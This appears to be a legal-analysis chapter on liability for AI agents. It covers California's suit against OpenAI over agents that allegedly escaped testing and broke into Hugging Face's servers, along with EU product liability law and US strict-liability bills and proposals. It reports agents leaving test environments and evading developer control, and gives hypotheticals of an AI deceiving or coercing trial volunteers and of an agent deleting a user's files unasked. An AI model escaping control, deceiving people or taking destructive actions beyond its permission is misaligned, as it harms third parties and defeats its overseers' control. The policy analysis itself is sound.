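On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not realise it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery more to the company's own alert on 19 July, although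 OpenAI matched its evidence with Hugging Face's the next day.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK. A loss of control is not necessarily a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The state says it cannot tell how serious the problem is because OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents.

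In one alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. If that is true, the delay would be strong evidence in a negligence claim by anyone the agent had harmed, because OpenAI already knew what could happen.

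OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said that it has published detailed findings, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Pusateri's point about other labs may persuade people that California should regulate the whole industry, but it could hurt OpenAI in court because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable.

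The nuisance claim is the more novel of the two. California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and judges also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

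OpenAI will probably answer that a break-in violates the rights of the company whose computers the agents enter, and that many private rights do not add up to a public one. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* supports this view, since it distinguishes a public right from each individual's right not to be injured. California's courts have been more flexible. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The poisoned children lived in private houses, but the court thought the community had a shared interest in safe housing. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. A court could plausibly extend this reasoning to a shared interest in safe computer networks, but the paint was already on the walls of many homes, while most of the harm California fears from OpenAI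 has not happened.

Nuisance law is useful to California because it lets a court order a defendant to remove a danger before it injures more people. The state wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would be a containment duty written by a judge. It would bind OpenAI but not its competitors, and the judge would have to revise it as the models changed.

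The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove the fraud claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's safety statements were likely to deceive people. This gives developers an awkward incentive to promise less, so that they have fewer statements to defend. The claims of unlawful and unfair conduct do not depend on what OpenAI promised.

The state is asking for injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one, the two companies would owe $400,000 together. If each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction counts as one, they would owe $88 million. Counting misleading statements could produce a larger sum. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld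 penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of its misleading communications about pelvic implants. Under any of these methods, the amount has little to do with the harm. The penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would receive none of the money, just as a bereaved family received none of a deodand.

### Other states and private claimants

By early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had written to OpenAI telling it to keep all records of the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. They also called on it to protect employees who report misconduct and to stop the tests until it could show that they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena, which its attorney general's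 *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August.

A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in a California court in late September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property themselves, and for public nuisance only if they suffered a special injury that the general public did not. Hugging Face could meet both requirements more easily than a campaigning organisation. Press reports of California's suit mention no claim by Hugging Face, which generally has until July 2028 to bring one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

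## The European Union's product liability law and its abandoned AI directive

Nearly six years before the break-in at Hugging Face, the European Parliament drafted a liability law specifically for AI systems that act on their own. The draft would have made the people who run such systems liable, as Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic personality. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the resolution containing the full draft, asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to put forward a regulation. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

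### Parliament's scheme of 2020

The draft made the operator of an AI system liable, because an operator controls a risk much as a car's owner does. The operator could be the business that decides how to use the system, or the company that continuously shapes and supports the technology behind it, which is often the developer. A developer that was also the system's only operator would fall under the draft, but one that only supported other operators would usually fall under product liability law.

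Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The Commission would list these systems and review the list at least every six months, though Parliament left the first list blank. Operators could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. California's AB 316 now bars the same argument. Operators would not be liable for harm caused by *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event.

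For unlisted systems, liability depended on fault, but the operator had to disprove it. It could do so by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed every update. If a hacker had interfered with the system and could not be traced or had no money, the operator still had to pay.

An unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm would become subject to strict liability, like an ox with a record of goring. If the Commission then listed the system, strict liability would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. The Mishnah's rule was more lenient, since the owner of an ox newly proven to be a habitual gorer still owed only half damages for the earlier attacks.

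The caps on compensation were the weakest part of the draft. An operator of a high-risk system would owe at most €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Parliament defended these low caps by saying that the regulation dealt with harm to one person from one operation of a system. But the draft also made all the victims of an operation share the same maximum. If an escaped agent wiped the computers of ten companies and cost each €1 million, each would receive €100,000. A court would also have had to decide whether 700 agents attacking together counted as one operation or 700.

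### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission's much weaker AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, contained no strict liability and no duty to insure. Victims would still have sued under each country's fault-based law, but a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, and would have presumed that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Once a victim had established a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach influenced what the AI system did.

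Under the abandoned directive, if a company failed to monitor an agent that wiped a customer's records, the customer would have had to show that the company had a duty to monitor the agent and that the agent had wiped the records. The court could then have presumed that the lack of monitoring caused the agent to wipe them. This would have helped customers when nobody could explain a model's behaviour, but a careful company would still have owed nothing.

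In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of that year and connects it with European worries about over-regulation after the United States turned toward deregulation. The two explanations are compatible, since governments worried about over-regulation had little reason to agree on a new liability law.

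### Software as a product

A companion proposal from 2022 did become law as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction moved that date one day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports. Older products stay under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them, and an AI system's continued learning can count as such a modification.

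Software is now a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

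Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence for software and for missing safety updates while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that hosts its own model can always update it, so the developer stays liable for a defect that it introduces after release. Control probably ends when a copy of the model gets onto a stranger's computer, but the victim can argue that the model's tendency to escape was itself a defect, and was present before the model escaped.

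The directive sets no cap on damages and forbids member states to set one. But it does not require insurance, so a small developer may still be unable to pay a judgment against it.

### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This largely addresses Huberman's worry that victims would have no remedy for behaviour nobody had foreseen.

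Long lists of warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is also not reduced because a hacker contributed to the harm. If an agent is defective because it obeys instructions hidden in a web page, its maker has to pay, much as the circus did in *Behrens*.

The keeper of a tiger still faces stricter liability than the maker of an AI agent, because the tiger's victim need not show that anything was wrong with the animal. The maker is liable only if the agent was less safe than the public may expect, and courts have not yet decided how safe that is. Because the test is what people are *entitled* to expect, a court can demand more safety than users are used to, even if developers argue that everyone knows agents make mistakes.

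### Evidence and undiscoverable defects

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant facing thousands of pages of an agent's logs.

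The court presumes that the product was defective in three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, including rules that require it to keep logs.
3. The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

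Germany will go further by also allowing its courts to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This is useful when a business sells an agent built on another company's model and does not hold the test results. However, a third party's refusal does not allow the court to presume a defect.

The manufacturer's most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science and technology. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer gains nothing by choosing not to test its model, whereas a keeper can benefit from ignorance under the third condition of the Animals Act. The preamble also applies the test for as long as the product is under the manufacturer's control. On that reading, a developer that hosts a model loses the defence once researchers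 can detect the flaw.

After the escapes of 2026, this defence is unlikely to work for agents that leave their permitted networks, though it is more likely to succeed for a completely new kind of failure. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions for particular products. Finland's draft law does not allow it at all.

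### How many countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reported that by late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, and twelve others had drafts. Germany published its Act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

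If a state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

Britain may follow the EU. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's strict liability rules, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Some American bills, described in the next section, would do something similar.

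### A household agent that deletes files

Suppose a woman in Munich subscribes to a household AI agent that came onto the market in January 2027 and runs on its maker's servers. She asks it to free up space on her laptop. It deletes her family photographs and her freelance invoices without checking with her. A recovery firm charges €900 to restore the photographs and €600 for the invoices.

She would argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent to ask before it permanently deletes anything. The maker might reply that deleting files is the normal way to free up space. She could then ask the court to order the maker to disclose its test results and the agent's logs. If the maker refused, the court would presume a defect. If the maker disclosed them but they were too complex to settle the matter, she would need to show only that a defect was likely. Causation should be easy to prove,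 because the logs would show the agent deleting the files.

The maker could not avoid liability by blaming an update from the week before, since it controls the updates. It would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered that agents delete files they should keep. A contract term limiting her claim to the subscription price, like the licence term in *Mortenson*, would have no effect. But if she had approved a list of files that included the photographs, the court could reduce or refuse her damages.

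She should therefore recover €900. She gets nothing for the invoices, because the directive excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately. It does cover physical property used for both.

| Loss | Result under the directive |
|---|---|
| €900 to recover the photographs | Covered |
| €600 to recover the invoices | Not covered |
| Photographs she can restore free from a backup | Normally no financial loss to compensate |
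| Distress at losing photographs for good | Covered only if national law compensates it |
| Damage to a laptop she uses for work and at home | Covered |
| Damage to a computer she uses only for work | Not covered |
| Private messages that the agent leaks | Not covered, though data protection law may help |

Few people would go to court over €900, especially if the maker disputed the technical evidence. But if the same fault deleted the files of 100,000 customers, their claims would total €90 million, and EU law allows approved consumer organisations to bring such claims in a single action.

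### An unreleased model that escapes from a test

Suppose a developer in Paris is testing an unreleased model, and its agents break into the servers of a German engineering company. The company spends €2 million investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its machines, and loses €1 million of orders. Its claim under the directive fails for three separate reasons. Only natural persons can claim for their own losses. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for work, professional data or pure economic loss. The developer can also defend itself by proving that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service.

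The company might argue that the developer had put the model into service. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product not yet placed on the market, and a company that develops a product for its own use can count as its manufacturer. But a court would probably regard a safety test as preparation for use. The argument would be stronger if the developer had already been using the model to write its software.

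If the agents had disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient, the directive would cover the injury, but this defence would probably still defeat the patient's claim because the model was unreleased. The directive therefore protects people from agents that a company sells, but mostly not from those it is still testing, which may be more dangerous. The preamble also excuses a manufacturer if someone else removed the product from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, which would cover a stolen model. Nuclear law, by contrast, keeps the operator liable after a theft.

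Parliament's 2020 draft would have helped the engineering company more. It covered the operation of AI systems whether or not they were on sale, and it allowed companies to claim for damaged property. The developer would have been strictly liable if the Commission had listed that type of system, and otherwise liable unless it proved that it had taken care. But the cap for listed systems would have allowed the company to recover at most €1 million of its €3 million loss.

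The company can still rely on national law, because the directive does not affect claims on grounds other than a product defect. In Germany it could sue for negligent damage to its property. Some German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that stored it. But this kind of claim generally excludes pure economic loss, so the company would have difficulty recovering for the lost orders unless they resulted from the damage to the machines. It would also have weaker rights to see the developer's logs than the woman who lost her photographs, because the new disclosure rules are part of the Product Liability Act.

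French law may be more favourable to claimants. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable, without proof of fault, for damage done by things in their custody, and French courts compensate financial loss more readily than German ones. It is unsettled whether software is a "thing" in this sense.

A member state could probably close the gap. It cannot adopt stricter rules on defective products, but the directive's preamble lists strict liability for genetically engineered organisms among the national rules that the directive leaves in place. By the same reasoning, a country could make whoever runs an AI agent strictly liable for its escape, as long as liability depended on running the agent and not on a defect. Denmark is relying on the same exception to keep its own rules on distributors, and Reed Smith expects distributors to question whether those rules fall entirely outside the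 directive. Developers would probably challenge a national law on escaped agents in the same way.

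## Proposals to make AI developers strictly liable

American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several laws to cover harm that an AI agent does to people who never bought or used it, which the European directive mostly leaves out. Some would make the developer pay even if it had taken reasonable care. None of the proposals has passed. Most would also leave victims of a large enough disaster without full compensation, as happened with PG&E's victims' trust, because the developer could not pay for all the harm under any standard of liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil designed his proposal to address that problem.

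### Charging for a disaster before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, as Porcaro later did. Developers would be strictly liable for harm that comes from what makes these systems unusually dangerous, such as abilities nobody predicted or goals nobody can reliably control. Ordinary liability rules would still apply if, for example, a program missed a tumour because it was bad at reading X-rays.

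Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for the dangerous cases. A victim normally has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably do what its developer wants, so there may be no such precaution. Courts rarely ask whether a reasonable company would have built the model at all.

Strict liability alone deters too little when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, and a disaster that killed most people would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Weil would therefore make developers pay for these risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them.

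In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough willing volunteers. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The developer can afford to compensate them, but it was lucky that the system's willingness to do this came to light in a drug trial. The same system might do far worse with a more ambitious task. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened instead. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement because the damages are meant to make the developer pay for the risk it took.

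In simplified form, the punitive damages in each smaller accident that the developer can pay for are *D = (p × L) ÷ q*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is its cost, and *q* is the chance of the smaller accident.

Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million. For developers to pay that much per project on average, punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be $1 billion, because it happens in only about one of every hundred such projects.

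Now suppose a $3 million safeguard would halve both risks. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much a court may award. The figures exclude the developer's own losses in the disaster.

| What the developer owes after the smaller accident | Expected damages without the safeguard | Expected damages with it | Does a $3 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in compensation | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
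| Compensation plus nine times as much in punitive damages | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| Compensation plus $1 billion in punitive damages | $10.1 million | $5.05 million | Yes |

A crude version of the formula would also reward the wrong precautions. A filter might halve the chance of the smaller accident without making the disaster any less likely. If the award stayed at $1 billion, the filter would save the developer as much as the real safeguard, even though it only removed warnings. The court would have to raise the award to $2 billion to cancel that saving. Weil's full version deals with this by concentrating punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also make the disaster less likely.

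### The Constitution and the odds

The US Supreme Court would probably not let a jury award the $1 billion. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), Utah's highest court had awarded a couple $145 million in punitive damages against their insurer, on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court overturned the award and said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. The ratio in the example is 100 to 1. At nine times the compensation, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages and would not buy the safeguard.

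The Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it explained that only potential harm to the claimant counts, and that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Nearly all the victims of the disaster Weil describes would not be parties.

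A legislature might be able to set penalties that are larger relative to the harm than a jury could. In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld a statutory penalty of $75 against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, a ratio of about 114 to 1. The Court asked only whether the sum was wholly out of proportion to the offence. A statute that set out the penalty formula in advance would also give developers fair warning. The money could go to a public fund, which seems better than giving $1 billion to someone who has lost $10 million.

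The harder problem is proving how likely a disaster was. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000, the award in the example could be anything from $100 million to $100 billion. Weil can reply that regulators and insurers have to make the same guess, and that a court makes it later, with evidence of how the system failed. That is fair, but the evidence mostly shows what kind of failure is possible, and is much less useful for estimating how often such a failure would end in catastrophe. The formula also produces no award unless a smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

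### Four texts and one break-in

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, from 2025, is close to the strict liability half of Weil's proposal. It would make developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the AI system if the system's conduct would have been negligent or an intentional tort had a human done it. The bill would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. As in vicarious liability, the system is treated like a human employee. The developer would be liable however carefully it had trained the model, but not if, for example, a child ran in front of a van that the system was driving faultlessly.

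The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, treats AI systems as products (US Senate, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, 2025). It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise, and strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. But a claimant who blames the design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which Lior thought very difficult to do for AI. The only exception is for a design that was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

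The most sweeping text is a model bill for state legislatures by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It applies to frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, and draws the line at a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which has four forms:

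1. the deaths of at least 100 people;
2. substantial injury or illness in at least 500;
3. significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
4. more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over a year. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model is liable for the whole loss and can then claim a share from the others. No developer can argue that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, a defence that California's AB 316 already bars.

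| | Rhode Island S 358 | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Catastrophic harm |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer; sometimes the business deploying the system | All frontier developers behind the model |
| When the developer does not pay | The user or a modifier intended or could have foreseen the conduct | Someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause | The harm falls below the thresholds |
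| Who can sue | The injured person | Individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general |

The fourth text is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a liability regime they call ambitious. Such liability is not necessarily strict, because a law can still excuse a developer that took care. The rest of the bill is mostly regulation. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. An earlier announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,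 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much it matters what triggers strict liability. Hugging Face would have a good claim under the Rhode Island bill, because a human who knowingly entered its servers would have committed a tort and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to do so. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove what OpenAI intended.

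The AI LEAD Act would probably not help. Its test applies to a design as it was at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. Although the Act's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", its list of who can sue includes individuals and public officials but not companies.

The ARCH Act covers models in development, but it would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, where nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. If an agent destroyed $900 million of property, the property's owners would get nothing under the Act, though they could sue under other laws. If it destroyed $1.1 billion, the developer would be liable for all of it. The Act thus imposes strict liability mainly where the developer is least likely to be able to pay. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future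 of Life Institute's own summary, describes these harms as too large for any insurer to absorb, and the Act does not require developers to insure. The infrastructure trigger is more useful, because a developer might be able to pay for the damage from a brief power failure. Weil's proposal instead collects money from developers while the harm is still small.

The AI LEAD Act has no insurance requirement either. It instead addresses the judgment-proof problem by letting the victim sue the business that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That gives businesses a reason to buy from solvent developers, though it may ruin a small firm that chose badly.

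Two other federal drafts overlap with these. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, which borrows the AI LEAD Act's main claims against developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft also counts financial harm among the losses. That could matter a great deal to victims of an escaped agent, who often have only financial losses. In October Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

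### Duties to contain and report

The frontier AI laws that states have passed mostly require disclosure. The main example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight. A developer that breaks its framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to contain models is therefore enforceable, but each developer writes its own terms.

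SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify as a loss of control. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and California could dispute each of those conditions.

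Fifteen days is a long time to allow for reporting the escape of a system that can copy itself. The developer reports to the state, and this part of the law doesn't require it to warn the company whose computers its agents have entered. Other developers, who most need the warning, learn little because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

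New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Its penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue, and they do not go to the victims. The laws may have a larger indirect effect, because a victim who sues for negligence can point to precautions that the developer promised but did not take.

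Some bills would also regulate how developers control their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. A shutdown requirement does nothing about a copy running outside its developer's servers, and it doesn't help if the developer doesn't know there is a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its agents, but for days it didn't know they were inside another company's systems.

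Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government stop a model in some cases where its developer loses control of it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent disaster caused by a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the developer losing control of the model. The disaster would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Outside evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it.

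The draft bill would allow action before the harm occurs, unlike damages or the ARCH Act's penalties. But its threshold is so high that a court would have to predict a catastrophe from an escape that had so far done little damage. The court would face the same dispute over probabilities as one applying Weil's formula. The bill would also override some state laws, including rules on incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

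### Certificates as a defence

Other proposals offer developers protection in return for precautions, as Florida does for certified burners. The best known is California's SB 813, from 2025. Under an early version, the attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems could use the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The certifiers would compete for business, and supporters hoped this would keep standards up to date with the technology better than a regulator could. Competition could also lower standards, since developers choose their certifier and a strict one may lose customers.

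The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would rely on disclosure instead of inspection. If a developer published information about its training data and testing, the Act would protect it from lawsuits over products used by professionals such as doctors. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes this as transparency in exchange for limited liability. This exchange is reasonable when a doctor can use the information to decide whether to rely on the product, but a stranger whose server an agent enters has made no such decision.

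A certificate is evidence of care, which is not a defence under strict liability. A law that made developers strictly liable but accepted a certificate as a defence would in effect be a negligence rule for certified developers, with an official checklist as the standard of care. The AI LEAD Act handles official standards more sensibly. It treats a product that breaks a safety regulation as defective, but a product that complies may still be defective, so developers have a reason both to meet the standard and to keep looking for dangers it misses.

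### Where the proposals stand

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois audit requirement | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Held for further study in 2025; not enacted |
| California SB 813 | Not enacted in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025; referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
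| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025; not enacted |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft of March 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Model bill of July 2026, for states to adopt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; since revised |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, which the press reported in October 2026 |
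| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of December 2026 |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress and may find some Republican support, but President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers that companies police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

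### Lost innovation

Opponents of strict liability fear that it would slow useful research or drive it abroad. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues instead that liability and innovation can work together, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary of the bill, says that companies would remain free to develop beneficial systems.

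Strict liability would stop some AI projects. In Shavell's model, it should stop those worth less than the harm they are expected to do. But as Trout argued in defending a cap on liability, it can also stop worthwhile projects whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million, bring $200 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, and do $80 million of expected harm. Society would gain $170 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million and would not build it. A subsidy could fix this only if the government could tell which projects deserved one.

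Moving abroad would do little to shield a developer from liability. The ARCH Act applies if the harm reaches a resident of the state or if people there can use the model, wherever the company trained it. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before deploying their systems there. A judgment could still be hard to collect from a company with no American property.

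### Users who could have prevented the harm

A business that gives an agent the password to its whole network, when the agent needs only one folder, creates a danger the developer may not know about. Making the developer pay for all the harm would give the business less reason to be careful. Developers also use their contracts to place responsibility on customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

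A user can restrict an agent's access, but cannot retrain the model or inspect how it behaved in tests. The Future of Life Institute objects to contracts that push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model. The ARCH Act would make such contracts unenforceable for catastrophic harm. But it would also place heavy liability on developers, requiring them to pay even when a criminal deliberately uses the model to cause the catastrophe. A careless business would remain liable under other laws, but a victim would naturally sue the developer, which is richer and would have no defence.

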